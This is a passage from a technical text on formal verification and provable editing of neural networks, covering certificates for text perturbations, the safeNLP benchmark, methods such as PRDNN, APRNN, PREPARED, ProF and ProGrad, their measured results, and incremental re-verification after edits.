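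Enumeration becomes impractical when many words can change together. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A verifier can instead enclose the vectors for each word and its synonyms in a box and try to prove the property for all combinations at once. A successful proof covers every version, but the proof may fail even when every real sentence is safe, because the boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word.

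Even when the proof is valid, the usefulness of such a certificate depends on its list of substitute words. A thesaurus may list "punch" for "hit", which makes little sense in "the film was a hit", so the verifier wastes effort on sentences that nobody would write. It also won't list a new slang word that users have started to type, so the certificate doesn't cover sentences where that word is the substitute.

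Spelling mistakes require a different measure of distance, such as Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. "Film" is at distance 1 from "films" and distance 2 from "flim", because swapping neighbouring letters takes two edits.

A certificate that covers a small ball around a sentence's original embeddings may not cover a misspelling of that sentence. One typing error can split a familiar word into several tokens, each with its own embedding, which lengthens the sequence and shifts every later token. Even if the number of tokens stays the same, the new embedding may be far from the old one.

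Enumeration works again when very few edits are allowed. A 100-character sentence, with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, has 2,600 possible replacements, 2,627 different strings with one insertion, and at most 100 with one deletion, so checking every one-edit case takes at most 5,327 runs of the classifier. Two edits require roughly 14 million runs, and three require tens of billions.

A proof can avoid this growth by bounding how much a single edit can change the margin. If the bound is L for every possible string, k edits can change the margin by at most kL. With L = 1, a sentence with margin 2.5 is certified for any two edits. Once L is known, certifying a sentence takes one run of the network. But L must hold for the most sensitive string, so it may be far too pessimistic for a given sentence. Training can help by keeping L small, much as certified training favours networks with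 tight bounds.

A substitution certificate and an edit certificate don't imply each other. "Good" and "excellent" may be synonyms, but they are many edits apart. "Now" and "not" are one edit apart but have very different meanings, so a classifier that keeps its label when one replaces the other might be making a mistake.

### Verifying a small classifier on fixed embeddings

In the safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP, a transformer language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and a small ReLU network sorts the vectors into two classes. The verifier analyses only the ReLU network, which has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters.

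Ladner and colleagues describe one such network for each of two tasks. The first is recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The second concerns medical questions, where a chatbot might give harmful advice.

To build a query, the designers took a sentence from the positive class and produced variations meant to preserve its meaning. Some changed characters or words, and others were paraphrases written by a language model. The designers then computed a vector for each variation and drew the smallest box containing all the vectors. The property to verify is that the small network assigns every point in the box to the positive class. Since Sentence-BERT gives every sentence a vector of the same length, one box can cover typing errors, synonyms and complete rewordings, which a ball around individual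 words cannot.

The benchmark has 1,080 queries, each with a 20-second limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all of them, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The designers chose the queries at random from the available boxes, without removing easy ones, so the proved share of 38.7% is a reasonable estimate of how often the property holds for boxes built this way.

SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a query, also found all 662 counterexamples, but it proved only 161 properties.

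Each of the 662 counterexamples is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence with that vector, so they don't show that rewording would fool the classifier on 61.3% of the sentences. For example, a box around two variations at (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (1, 0), which may be nothing like either of them. A box in 30 dimensions has far more such corners, and one odd paraphrase can make it much larger.

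The 418 proofs cover all of the variations used to build the box, but running the classifier on those variations would have been enough to check them. A proof also guarantees the result for any other sentence whose vector falls inside the box. A new paraphrase may fall outside it, and the proofs don't show which ones will, because the verifier doesn't analyse Sentence-BERT.

The queries also test for only one kind of error, classifying a positive sentence as negative. A network that classified every sentence as positive would satisfy all 1,080 properties, but a chatbot using it would reply to every message by saying that it is a machine. The number of proofs is therefore meaningful only alongside the classifier's accuracy on negative sentences.

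## How a network is edited so that a property provably holds

A counterexample shows that a network breaks a property, but someone still has to fix the network. Training it further on the faulty inputs guarantees nothing, even about those inputs, and may spoil behaviour that was correct before. Provable editing changes some of the network's parameters (its weights and constants) in a way that guarantees the property afterwards. Tao and Thakur state the problem as

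minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ subject to N(x; θ′) in Q for all x in P

where θ stands for the original parameters and θ′ for the new ones. An editor usually has to enforce several properties at once, one for each region in an edit set, such as the boxes around a list of misclassified images.

Without the minimisation, the problem can have useless solutions. One can satisfy a single property by setting all the last layer's weights to zero and its constants to some point in Q, but the network then gives the same output for every input. For comparison, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, built a program that checks whether an input lies in P and, if so, overrides the network's answer. The program leaves the answers for all other inputs unchanged, so it doesn't correct similar mistakes just outside P. Editors keep the change in the parameters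 small to try to preserve the network's other behaviour, but even a small change to one weight can affect the output for every input.

A verifier searches for the worst input to a network with fixed weights. An editor must choose weights for which even the worst input satisfies the property, and which input is worst depends on those weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) note in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-hard even if only one layer may change. The problem becomes easy if P is a finite list of inputs and only the last layer changes, provided that layer has no activation function. The values entering the layer then stay fixed for each input, so the outputs are linear in the unknown weights and a linear programming solver can find the smallest edit.

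### Checked and constructed guarantees

One way to get a guarantee is to run an ordinary editing method in a loop with a verifier. Tao and Thakur built such loops to compare with their own method. Each round adjusts the parameters, for example by training on counterexamples. Once an attack no longer finds a violation, the loop calls the verifier, and the loop stops only if the verifier proves every property. The proof applies to the final network regardless of how it was edited, so the loop can use any editing method.

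But the loop isn't guaranteed to end. It may keep fixing one counterexample and creating another. With an incomplete verifier such as DeepT, it may also continue past a valid edit because the verifier can't prove that the property holds.

The alternative is to write down conditions on the unknown parameters that imply the property, and have a solver find parameters that meet them. Any solution is then a valid edit, though it is still sensible to run a verifier on the result to catch bugs in the editing software. The main obstacle is that a network multiplies unknown parameters together and applies nonlinear activation functions to the results, and linear programming allows neither.

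### Decoupled networks

Changing a weight in front of a ReLU changes the slope of the output and moves the point at which the neuron switches on. PRDNN, the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, separates these effects by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and only determines which neurons are active. The second copy computes the output with the edited weights, using the active and inactive states from the first. For a given input, the output is then linear in the weights of any one layer of the second copy.

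On inputs from 0 to 2, an example network in their paper computes

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

which is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the first output should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. Let a and b be the changes to the two neurons' weights on x, and c the change to the second neuron's constant. That neuron is inactive at 0.5 and active at 1.5, so the conditions are

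−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c ≤ 0.

The smallest total change is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0. An ordinary network with these new weights would fail because its second neuron would switch on at about x = 0.47 instead of x = 1, and the output at 0.5 would be about −0.73. In the decoupled network, the neuron stays off until x = 1, where the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47. The edit meets both conditions but makes the network's function discontinuous.

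Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that if the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer of the decoupled network can satisfy the conditions. The user can still try another layer.

When P is a polytope, PRDNN divides it into regions on which the network is linear and imposes the conditions at every corner of every region. This is enough because a linear function's output at any point in a region is a weighted average of its outputs at the corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur expect the number of regions to grow roughly as mᵈ for m neurons and a d-dimensional polytope. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons and five inputs, that is about 2.4 × 10¹² regions. In practice, PRDNN works on lines and planes, such as the line of images from a clear photograph to a foggy version of it.

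### Keeping the architecture

APRNN, the method of Tao and colleagues, returns an ordinary network with the same layers as the original. It adds constraints to the linear program that keep each ReLU in a chosen state at each listed input, usually its state in the original network. In a single pass, it can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. Under these restrictions, the output at each listed input is linear in the unknowns.

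A network edited to meet the conditions at a polytope's vertices can still violate them inside the polytope. In one example, the output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. An edit constrained only at the two ends gives 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3, but 0.532 at x = 2, because a neuron switches state between the ends.

APRNN therefore also requires every ReLU to have the same state at all vertices of the polytope. If the weighted sum of a first-layer neuron has the same sign at every vertex, it has that sign throughout the polytope, so the neuron never switches state there. The same argument then applies to each later layer. The whole network is therefore linear on the polytope, and correct outputs at the vertices guarantee correct outputs everywhere in it.

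This works well if the polytopes have few vertices. For one ACAS Xu network, Tao and colleagues divided the inputs covered by five safety properties into 27,600 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles, with six vertices each. The edit took 102 seconds, and the edited network satisfied all five properties on every valid input they apply to.

A box around a CIFAR-10 photograph, in contrast, has 2³⁰⁷² vertices. Tao and colleagues still obtained a guarantee for high-dimensional images by choosing a set with fewer vertices. They rotated a misclassified foggy "8" to seven angles and used the resulting pictures as vertices. The guarantee covers all blends of these pictures. It doesn't generally cover the digit rotated to an angle in between, because averaging the pixels of two rotated pictures does not give a picture at the average angle.

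### Bounds written in the unknown weights

PREPARED (Tao and Thakur, 2024) keeps a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, as interval arithmetic does, but treats these bounds as unknowns in a linear program, alongside the network's parameters. It does not need vertices or fixed activation states.

In the first layer that it edits, each input x lies between known numbers l and u, and the weight w is unknown. The largest value of wx is either wl or wu, depending on the sign of w. PREPARED covers both cases by introducing an unknown v with

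v ≥ wl and v ≥ wu.

The upper bound on a weighted sum is the total of these v's plus the neuron's constant. The lower bound works the same way, with ≤ in place of ≥. This step loses no precision, since the solver can set each v equal to the larger of the two products.

A ReLU whose input is at most v has an output of at most r if

r ≥ v and r ≥ 0.

A verifier normally uses the sloping upper line from the triangle relaxation, but drawing that line requires a numerical range for the neuron's input. With editable weights, the range would have to cover every edit the solver might choose, which would make the line nearly useless. The two inequalities hold for any range.

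The lower bound is less precise. If the ReLU's input is at least z, its output is at least the larger of z and 0, but linear constraints can't express "at most the larger of two numbers" without an either/or choice. PREPARED instead uses cz, the same kind of lower line as in CROWN, with the slope c fixed in advance between 0 and 1. The bound is exact with c = 1 for a neuron that is always active and with c = 0 for one that may be inactive.

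The bounds on the inputs to the next weighted sum depend on the weights being edited, so multiplying them by another unknown weight would make the problem quadratic. PREPARED avoids this by freezing the weights of all later layers, usually at their original values, and letting only their constants change. The usual interval rule for weighted sums is then linear in the unknown bounds.

At the output, PREPARED checks each inequality in Q using the least favourable bound for each score. For local robustness, the upper bound on every other class's score must be below the lower bound on the correct class's score, even if no single input produces both extremes.

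For the first edited layer, with m inputs and n outputs, the linear program needs 4mn + 2n constraints per property. A layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs needs 20,500, so an edit set of 50 boxes needs about a million. This is manageable because linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Tao and Thakur also derive constraints for tanh, sigmoid and ELU activations. If a property allows a choice between several output sets, the method needs a mixed-integer solver and is no longer guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

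### An example with one weight

Take the network N(x) = 3 − ReLU(wx) with w = 2 and x between −1 and 2. The property is that N(x) is never negative. It fails at x = 2, where the output is −1. If only w can change, the linear program is

minimise t subject to

- t ≥ w − 2 and t ≥ 2 − w, so that t is at least the size of the change
- v ≥ −w and v ≥ 2w, so that v is at least wx for every allowed x
- r ≥ v and r ≥ 0, so that r is at least ReLU(wx)
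- 3 − r ≥ 0, which is the property.

The constraints v ≥ 2w, r ≥ v and r ≤ 3 together require w ≤ 1.5, so the solver returns w = 1.5, with v = r = 3 and t = 0.5. The result holds for every x in the range, even though x does not appear in the program. The edit is also the smallest that works in this case, because the property depends only on an upper bound for a single neuron, and that bound is exact.

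### Editing only the last layers

PREPARED can edit only the last few layers and leave the earlier ones unchanged. It then needs numerical bounds on the values entering the first edited layer. Tao and Thakur compute these bounds with an ordinary verifier (DeepPoly, auto_LiRPA or DeepT), which propagates P through the unchanged layers and encloses the result in a box. The linear program guarantees the property for every point in the box, and so for every input in P.

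The size of the program then depends only on the edited layers, which lets the method work on a 12-layer BERT classifier. DeepT bounds the attention layers, and the final edit changes only the last layer, so PREPARED never has to handle attention with unknown weights.

The guarantee also requires these bounds to be sound, so a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA's handling of average pooling could invalidate an edit even if the linear program was correct. Rounding in the solver or the deployed network can also invalidate an edit when a constraint holds by only a small margin.

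### Why an editor can miss a valid edit

PREPARED searches only for parameters whose bounds prove the property, which takes polynomial time, whereas searching for any parameters that satisfy the property is NP-hard. It is therefore incomplete, much like a verifier that relies on relaxations. A valid edit may exist even when the linear program has no solution, and an edit the program does find may not be the smallest valid one.

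The network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(wx), with x between 0 and 2, must keep its output between −0.5 and 0.5, but when w = 2, its output at x = 2 is −2. Changing w to 1.25 is enough to fix this, since the output is then −0.25x. PREPARED can't find this edit if w is the only editable parameter, because its bounds don't account for both neurons receiving the same x. Its upper bound on the first neuron is 2 and its lower bound on the second is never above 0, so its upper bound on the output is at least 2 for every w.

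If the first neuron's weight is editable too, the program has a solution, which reduces both weights to 0.25. The total change is 2.5, while the total for the smallest valid edit is only 0.75.

Splitting the input range helps here, as it does for verifiers. With four equal pieces and c = 1, the program has a solution even if only w can change. The only such solution is w = 1, which makes the output zero everywhere.

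Loose bounds at the first edited layer can also make an edit impossible. Suppose two numbers enter the last layer. For one image in the edit set, perturbations produce the points (t, t) for t from 0 to 1. For another image, with a different label, they produce only (1, 0). The last layer could separate the two images by computing whether the first number exceeds the second by more than 0.5. But the box around the first image's points is the whole unit square, which includes (1, 0). PREPARED would have to assign both labels to that point, so it finds no edit. This can't happen with a single property if the last layer's weights are editable, because a constant output can always satisfy it. It becomes more likely as the edit set grows.

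Fixing the activation states can also make a method miss an edit that exists. In an example from Tao and colleagues, the output must be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. No straight line meets all three conditions, because its value at 3 would be the average of its values at 2.5 and 3.5, which is at most 0.45. PRDNN keeps the three points in one linear region, so it fails. APRNN also fails if it keeps them together, but it finds an edit when the user chooses different activation states for them.

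### Fairness over groups of similar people

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) applies constructed edits to individual fairness, which requires that people who differ only in sensitive attributes, such as gender or age, receive the same decision. For a person x, the paper's method, ProF, uses the set S(x) of inputs with the same non-sensitive attributes but different sensitive ones. A looser version also lets the non-sensitive attributes vary slightly.

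ProF first trains the earlier layers to narrow the bounds on the values entering the last layer. This makes unequal decisions less likely but does not rule them out. ProF then edits the last layer by solving a mixed-integer program. For each person x, the program uses a binary variable to set whether everyone in S(x) receives the positive or the negative decision.

An example in the paper shows why tighter bounds lead to smaller edits. The network computes

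y = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

and the decision is positive if y is at least 0. The sensitive attribute x₁ runs from 0 to 8, and x₂ may vary from −1 to 1. The input (4, 0) gives y = 0.2, but (8, 1) gives −0.6, so the decision is not the same for everyone in the set.

Interval bounds allow both neurons to output 14 at once, a total of 28. An editor that uses them must shrink both weights from −0.1 to about −0.036 to keep every decision positive. ProF uses linear bounds in terms of x₁ and x₂, which limit the total to 19.6, so weights of about −0.051 are enough. The true maximum total is 16, which would allow weights of −0.0625.

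With these linear bounds, the worst case no longer lies at the corner of a box, and PREPARED's way of handling unknown weights doesn't apply. Ma and colleagues use linear programming duality, a standard result, to replace the search for the worst case with a set of multipliers, so that the unknown weights never multiply the unknown neuron values. Ma and colleagues also prove that the resulting edit is never larger than the one from interval bounds.

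ProF guarantees that, for each person in the repair set, the network makes the same decision throughout S(x). It does not guarantee that the decision is right, and it doesn't cover anyone outside these sets. Ma and colleagues also report an average fairness improvement of 95.93% on full datasets, which they measured rather than proved.

### Constraints on gradients

The methods so far constrain a network's outputs. ProGrad, from *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) by Tao and Thakur, constrains the network's gradients, which describe how fast the output changes with each input number. It guarantees that the gradient at each input in a finite list satisfies a given set of linear inequalities.

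Like APRNN, ProGrad fixes the state of each ReLU at each listed input. The gradient is then a product of weight matrices, which is linear in the unknown matrix if there is only one. For y = 3·ReLU(wx) at x = 1, the gradient is 3w when w > 0. Two linear constraints in the program, w > 0 and 3w ≤ 1, are therefore enough to keep the gradient at or below 1.

Tao and Thakur used ProGrad to edit how the answers of two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, depend on each word of a film review. They measured this dependence with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one and uses the average to score each word or word part. After rescaling, the scores had to be within 0.05 of a larger model's on 100 sentences, or within 0.1 on 200 sentences. ProGrad met every requirement in both models. Two ordinary training methods,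 supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, never met more than about 67%.

These constraints apply only to the explanation scores on the listed sentences. They don't require the model to give the right answer, and they don't cover other sentences or nearby embeddings. Because the list is finite, anyone can confirm the result by computing the scores in the edited model. ProGrad's contribution is therefore finding the edit. An edit over a whole polytope also needs a proof, because testing can't cover infinitely many points.

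A guarantee at listed points can be mistaken for a broader one. In another experiment, Tao and Thakur trained a network to imitate a curve whose slope stays between −x and x, then used ProGrad to enforce these limits only at the training samples. They call the edited network safe, but its slope could still break the limits between samples.

### Edits to facts in language models

Developers also edit language models to change particular facts, such as who leads a country. They usually test such an edit by asking the question whose answer they changed, several rewordings of it, and questions about other countries whose answers should stay the same. A high success rate on this sample is evidence that the edit will work on similar prompts, but it doesn't rule out failure on a rewording they didn't test.

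A provable editor would first need a precise set P, and nobody has a list of linear inequalities that describes every way to ask who leads a country. Tao and Thakur acknowledge that formal properties may be hard or impossible to write for some purposes, such as chatbot safety. One could try to guarantee the new answer for each prompt on a list, or for a small ball around each prompt's embeddings, but rewordings outside those sets would still need testing.

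## What the measured results of provable edits show

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on a language model, two image classifiers, a set of competition benchmarks and a physics simulation. The main measure for the classifiers is efficacy, the share of the edit set on which the property holds after the edit. PREPARED guarantees nothing about other inputs, so any effect on them has to be measured separately.

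The main baselines are APRNN and a loop that alternates training with verification. In most tests, the loop trains with DL2, a method that turns a property into a loss and reduces that loss on inputs that violate the property.

### A language model checked with DeepT

The language model is a 12-layer BERT classifier that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative. The edit should make the label correct for every point within ℓ∞ distance ε of a sentence's embeddings. Tao and Thakur used DeepT, the zonotope verifier for transformers, to count how many sentences it could prove robust before and after each edit.

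| Method | Proved, ε = 0.0001 | Test accuracy | Time | Proved, ε = 0.0005 | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 60 of 66 | 84.07% | – | 24 or 25 of 26 | 84.07% | – |
| DL2 and DeepT in a loop | 52 of 66 | 82.97% | 12,108 s | 23 of 26 | 79.67% | 5,610 s |
| APRNN | 61 of 66 | 83.47% | 6 s | 23 of 26 | 81.32% | 5 s |
| PREPARED | 66 of 66 | 83.52% | 981 s | 26 of 26 | 82.42% | 326 s |

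(The starting count at ε = 0.0005 is 24 in the paper's text and 25 in its table. Either way, PREPARED ended with all 26.)

DeepT is incomplete, meaning it can fail to verify properties that are true, so each count gives only a lower bound on efficacy. After PREPARED's edit, the lower bound at ε = 0.0001 is 66 out of 66, so efficacy at that ε is exactly 100%, provided that DeepT is sound.

DeepT's confirmation isn't independent evidence, though. The linear program enforced the property on the box that DeepT had computed around the values entering the last layer. DeepT's zonotope lies inside this box, so, rounding errors aside, DeepT would always confirm an edit the program found. Its check could reveal a bug in the linear program but not in DeepT's attention bounds, because the edit and the check both rely on those bounds.

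The loop's result of 52 certified sentences out of 66 is much harder to interpret. The other 14 may also be robust, so efficacy could be anywhere from 78.8% to 100%. The count is eight lower than before the edit, but the drop doesn't prove that any sentence became less robust, because an edit can loosen a verifier's bound without changing the true margin.

Suppose two numbers u₁ and u₂ enter the last layer, and for every perturbation of some sentence they are equal and lie between 0 and 1. The verifier encloses them in the unit square. If the margin is

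0.2 + 0.1u₁ − 0.1u₂

the verifier's lower bound is 0.1, and the sentence is certified. An edit that changes both coefficients from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the bound to −0.1, and the certificate is lost. Yet the true margin is 0.2 before and after, because u₁ and u₂ always cancel. DeepT would handle this particular case exactly by giving both numbers the same unknown. But its zonotopes also contain values that the network never produces, so a new last layer can have the same effect.

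Tao and Thakur write that DL2 and APRNN decreased efficacy in most of these experiments, but their figures show a decrease only in the lower bound. The drop in test accuracy suggests that the loop did some real damage, but it doesn't show how much of that damage was on the edit set.

The size of PREPARED's own improvement is uncertain for the same reason. Six sentences had no proof before the edit, but some or all of them may already have been robust. The edit therefore raised true efficacy by between zero and six sentences, and it may have added proofs without making any more sentences robust.

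An attack on the unproved sentences could have narrowed these ranges. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) reports attacks alongside its proofs. The researchers edited a small two-layer transformer to remove one simple skill and preserve another, then tested how far the embeddings could move before the removal or the preservation failed. Bound propagation proved that the removal held up to a radius of 0.0091, and the attack broke it at 0.03. For two claims about the preserved skill, the proved radii were 0.0079 and 0.0098, and the attacks succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1. The true radius for the last claim could therefore be up to about ten times the proved one.

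The BERT result also doesn't extend to sentences in general. DeepT couldn't process every sentence in the validation set, so Tao and Thakur built their edit sets from those it could, using 66 at the smaller radius and 26 at the larger one. These sentences aren't a random sample, so the statistical calculation for new inputs described earlier doesn't apply. For sentences outside the edit set, the only reported measure is ordinary accuracy, which fell by 0.55 percentage points at the smaller radius and 1.65 at the larger one. It is unknown whether the model became more or less robust on those sentences.

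### Image classifiers checked with MN-BaB

For images, Tao and Thakur used MN-BaB, a complete verifier. They edited two CNN-7 networks produced by certified training, one for CIFAR-10 with 17.2 million parameters and one for TinyImageNet with 51.9 million. Each edit set contained 50 foggy photographs that the network had misclassified, and the edit had to make the network robust within a radius ε of every photograph, where ε was 0.5/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet.

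A misclassified image is itself a counterexample, so efficacy before the edit is known to be 0%. An increase to 50 out of 50 is therefore an improvement in the network itself, not just in what the verifier can prove.

The last column but one counts correct answers on 200 variants of the edited images with different amounts of fog.

| Images and method | Efficacy | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Foggy variants | Time |
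|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before editing | 0 of 50 | 79.24% | 75.77% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 75.25% | 71.45% | 189 | 88 s |
| CIFAR-10, DL2 loop | 50 of 50 | 73.59% | 70.42% | 197 | 4,780 s |
| CIFAR-10, SABR loop | 50 of 50 | 57.10% | 52.72% | 200 | 38 s |
| CIFAR-10, APRNN | 5 of 50 | 78.96% | 75.14% | 113 | 20 s |
| TinyImageNet, before editing | 0 of 50 | 28.85% | 20.46% | – | – |
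| TinyImageNet, PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 28.16% | 16.80% | 149 | 663 s |
| TinyImageNet, DL2 loop | 47 of 50 | 22.83% | 15.06% | 190 | 14,400 s (limit) |
| TinyImageNet, SABR loop | 50 of 50 | 20.24% | 13.38% | 192 | 230 s |
| TinyImageNet, APRNN | 12 of 50 | 28.75% | 18.61% | 115 | 417 s |

PREPARED kept the most accuracy of the methods that reached full efficacy, but it still had considerable side effects. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the edit gained 50 certificates for foggy photographs and lost a net 432 for ordinary ones.

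Part of that loss must reflect an actual drop in robustness. Before the edit, robust accuracy was at least 75.77%, the share of images MN-BaB had proved robust. After the edit, it was at most 75.25%, because the network misclassified the remaining images even without a perturbation. Robust accuracy therefore fell by between 0.52 and 7.79 percentage points.

The TinyImageNet figures are less conclusive. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.69 points, which on its own would make the edit look almost harmless. Certified accuracy fell by 3.66 points, nearly a fifth of its original value, but the possible ranges for robust accuracy, 20.46–28.85% before the edit and 16.80–28.16% after, largely overlap. A complete verifier usually leaves a much smaller share of inputs undecided than these ranges allow, but Tao and Thakur don't report that share. In the 2026 competition benchmark described earlier, it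 was 2.36% for a CNN-7 network at the same ε, which is enough to account for much of a 3.66-point change.

Tao and colleagues, who developed APRNN, measure side effects in two standard ways. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs unrelated to the edit, and generalisation is the accuracy gained on inputs that resemble the edit set. PREPARED's drawdown was 3.99 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on TinyImageNet. Its generalisation can't be calculated because the reported results don't include how many foggy variants the networks classified correctly before the edit.

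The edited networks can still be compared with each other on those variants. PREPARED did worse than the loops, especially on TinyImageNet, plausibly because it makes the smallest change that satisfies the listed properties. The SABR loop corrected nearly all the variants but lost 22 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a user has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

All these results come from one edit set per network. PREPARED is deterministic, so running it again on the same 50 images would presumably give the same result, but another 50 images might give a different drawdown.

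### Competition benchmarks and a physics model

Tao and Thakur also used 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition. They left out two because PREPARED's implementation lacked the sigmoid function, and a third, VGGNet-16, because computing bounds for its inner layers ran out of memory.

Each of 423 problems required fixing one violated property within 10 minutes. PREPARED solved all 423, taking at most 45 seconds on each. The DL2 loop, using α,β-CROWN as its verifier, solved 185, and a similar loop with APRNN solved 117.

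The perfect score is less surprising than it looks because, as the previous section explained, an editor can satisfy any single property by making the network's output constant. PREPARED searches for a small change instead, but it could alter each parameter by up to 10 in either direction, which is a loose limit for most networks. It matters more whether the edited networks still do their jobs, but Tao and Thakur couldn't measure this because the competition doesn't supply the data needed to test accuracy. The 423 successes therefore show that PREPARED is fast and widely applicable, but provide no evidence about side effects.

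A harder set of 66 problems required the network to satisfy all of its listed properties at once, including those it already satisfied. With an hour for each problem, PREPARED solved 62, the APRNN loop 48 and the DL2 loop 45. All three methods did well on the 42 problems that involve the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. On the other 24, PREPARED solved 20, the APRNN loop 8 and the DL2 loop 7.

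The DL2 loop solved none of the 47 single-property problems on ACAS Xu in 10 minutes each, but it solved 38 of the 42 all-property problems when it had an hour. Some of its single-property failures probably happened because it was too slow to finish in 10 minutes.

Three of PREPARED's four failures came from one benchmark, collins_rul_cnn. PREPARED fixed all 27 of its single-property problems but none of its three all-property problems. So even if an editor can enforce each property separately, it may not find one set of weights that satisfies them all. (Such weights may still exist, since PREPARED is incomplete.)

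In the physics test, a network imitates a simulation of hot rock rising through the Earth's mantle. The flow has to conserve mass, and nothing may cross the outer boundary. Tao and Thakur trained the network normally, then used PREPARED to enforce both conditions on the training states and every blend of them. On separate test states, the error in mass conservation fell from 1.59 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.42 × 10⁻¹², the same as in the simulation's own data, and the boundary error fell from 0.586 to 2.29 × 10⁻⁷. But the network's prediction error relative to the simulation rose from 0.26% to 0.50%.

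### Earlier proofs after an edit

A proof about a network applies only to its exact weights. When an edit changes those weights, no earlier proof applies to the new network, even if it concerns inputs unrelated to the edit. The properties may still hold, but they need new proofs.

On CIFAR-10, MN-BaB had proved robustness for 7,577 test images before the edit, but the edited network classified only 7,525 test images correctly. At least 52 images with a valid proof before the edit were therefore misclassified after it, even without any perturbation.

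One remedy is to add the old properties to the edit, as in the all-property problems, so that the new network satisfies them by construction. But each added property makes the linear program larger and a solution harder to find, and an editor can't list every input that users care about.

Another option is to verify the behaviour that should survive, before and after the edit. Uddin and colleagues did this with an exact solver on a very small transformer that used threshold gates instead of softmax. Switching off one attention head and three neurons removed the unwanted skill, but the radius within which the preserved skill provably worked fell from 0.034 to 0.013. The solver is exact for the queried set of inputs, which includes blends of tokens as well as real sequences, so the drop is a real loss of robustness on that set, not the result of looser bounds. In two smaller networks, a similar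 edit left the preserved skill's radius unchanged.

Retesting an edited network is useful but can't replace a new proof. Uddin and colleagues also edited 160 trained networks with four or five inputs and checked whether the removed skill survived. In three networks, the edit passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones, but the solver still found an input on which the old skill worked. Two million more random inputs didn't land in any of the regions where the skill survived.

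### Reusing earlier proof work

Re-verifying a large test set from scratch can take hundreds of hours. Incremental verification saves time by using the record of an earlier proof to guide the new one. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), it requires the two networks to have the same architecture and similar parameters. PREPARED and APRNN edits keep the architecture, so they meet at least the first condition.

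In the running example, f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), branch and bound computed one bound over the whole range, which failed, and then one on each side of x = 0, which succeeded. Suppose an edit reduces the coefficient of the second neuron from 1 to 0.9. The verifier can skip the first bound, which will probably fail again, and start with the two halves. The smallest value on each half is still 0.25, so the verifier needs two bounds instead of three.

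The verifier reuses only the list of cases, which covers every input whatever the weights are, because a neuron's input is always either negative or not. It must compute each bound again with the new weights. If the edit had reduced the coefficient to 0.3, f would be 0.25 − 0.4x for positive x, which is −0.15 at x = 1, so the property would be false even though the list of cases would still be valid.

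*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a complete verifier based on this idea. IVAN also removes splits that did little to improve the bounds the first time and prioritises those that helped most. In one of the paper's examples, verifying the changed network from scratch takes nine bound computations. Starting from the final cases of the old proof reduces this to five, and dropping an unhelpful first split reduces it to three. If the bounds for a remaining case are still too loose, IVAN splits that case further, so the method stays complete.

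For an edit to the last layer's weights, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old cases are sufficient if the total change δ satisfies

δ ≤ |L| / (‖C‖ · η)

where L is the old proof's lower bound, C lists the coefficients that turn the outputs into a margin, and η is the greatest length of the vector entering the last layer. In the running example, L is 0.25, ‖C‖ is 1 and η is √5, so the limit is about 0.11. The change from 1 to 0.9 is within it. The limit is cautious, since the property in fact holds for any coefficient above 0.375.

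Last-layer edits also leave all the bounds on earlier neurons valid, because the weights behind those neurons haven't changed. PREPARED's final edits to the BERT and image classifiers changed only the last layer, so a verifier that had saved its earlier bounds would only need to redo the last step for each case.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on networks whose weights had been rounded to 16 or 8 bits, not on provably edited ones. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. The largest speedup was 43 times, on a query where pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy queries gained little or ran slightly slower, but they took a small share of the total time.

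These savings depend on the change being small. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch on their five image classifiers. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five, because the old splits didn't suit the new network. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) similarly concludes that SMT solvers can't reuse many earlier results after a large modification.

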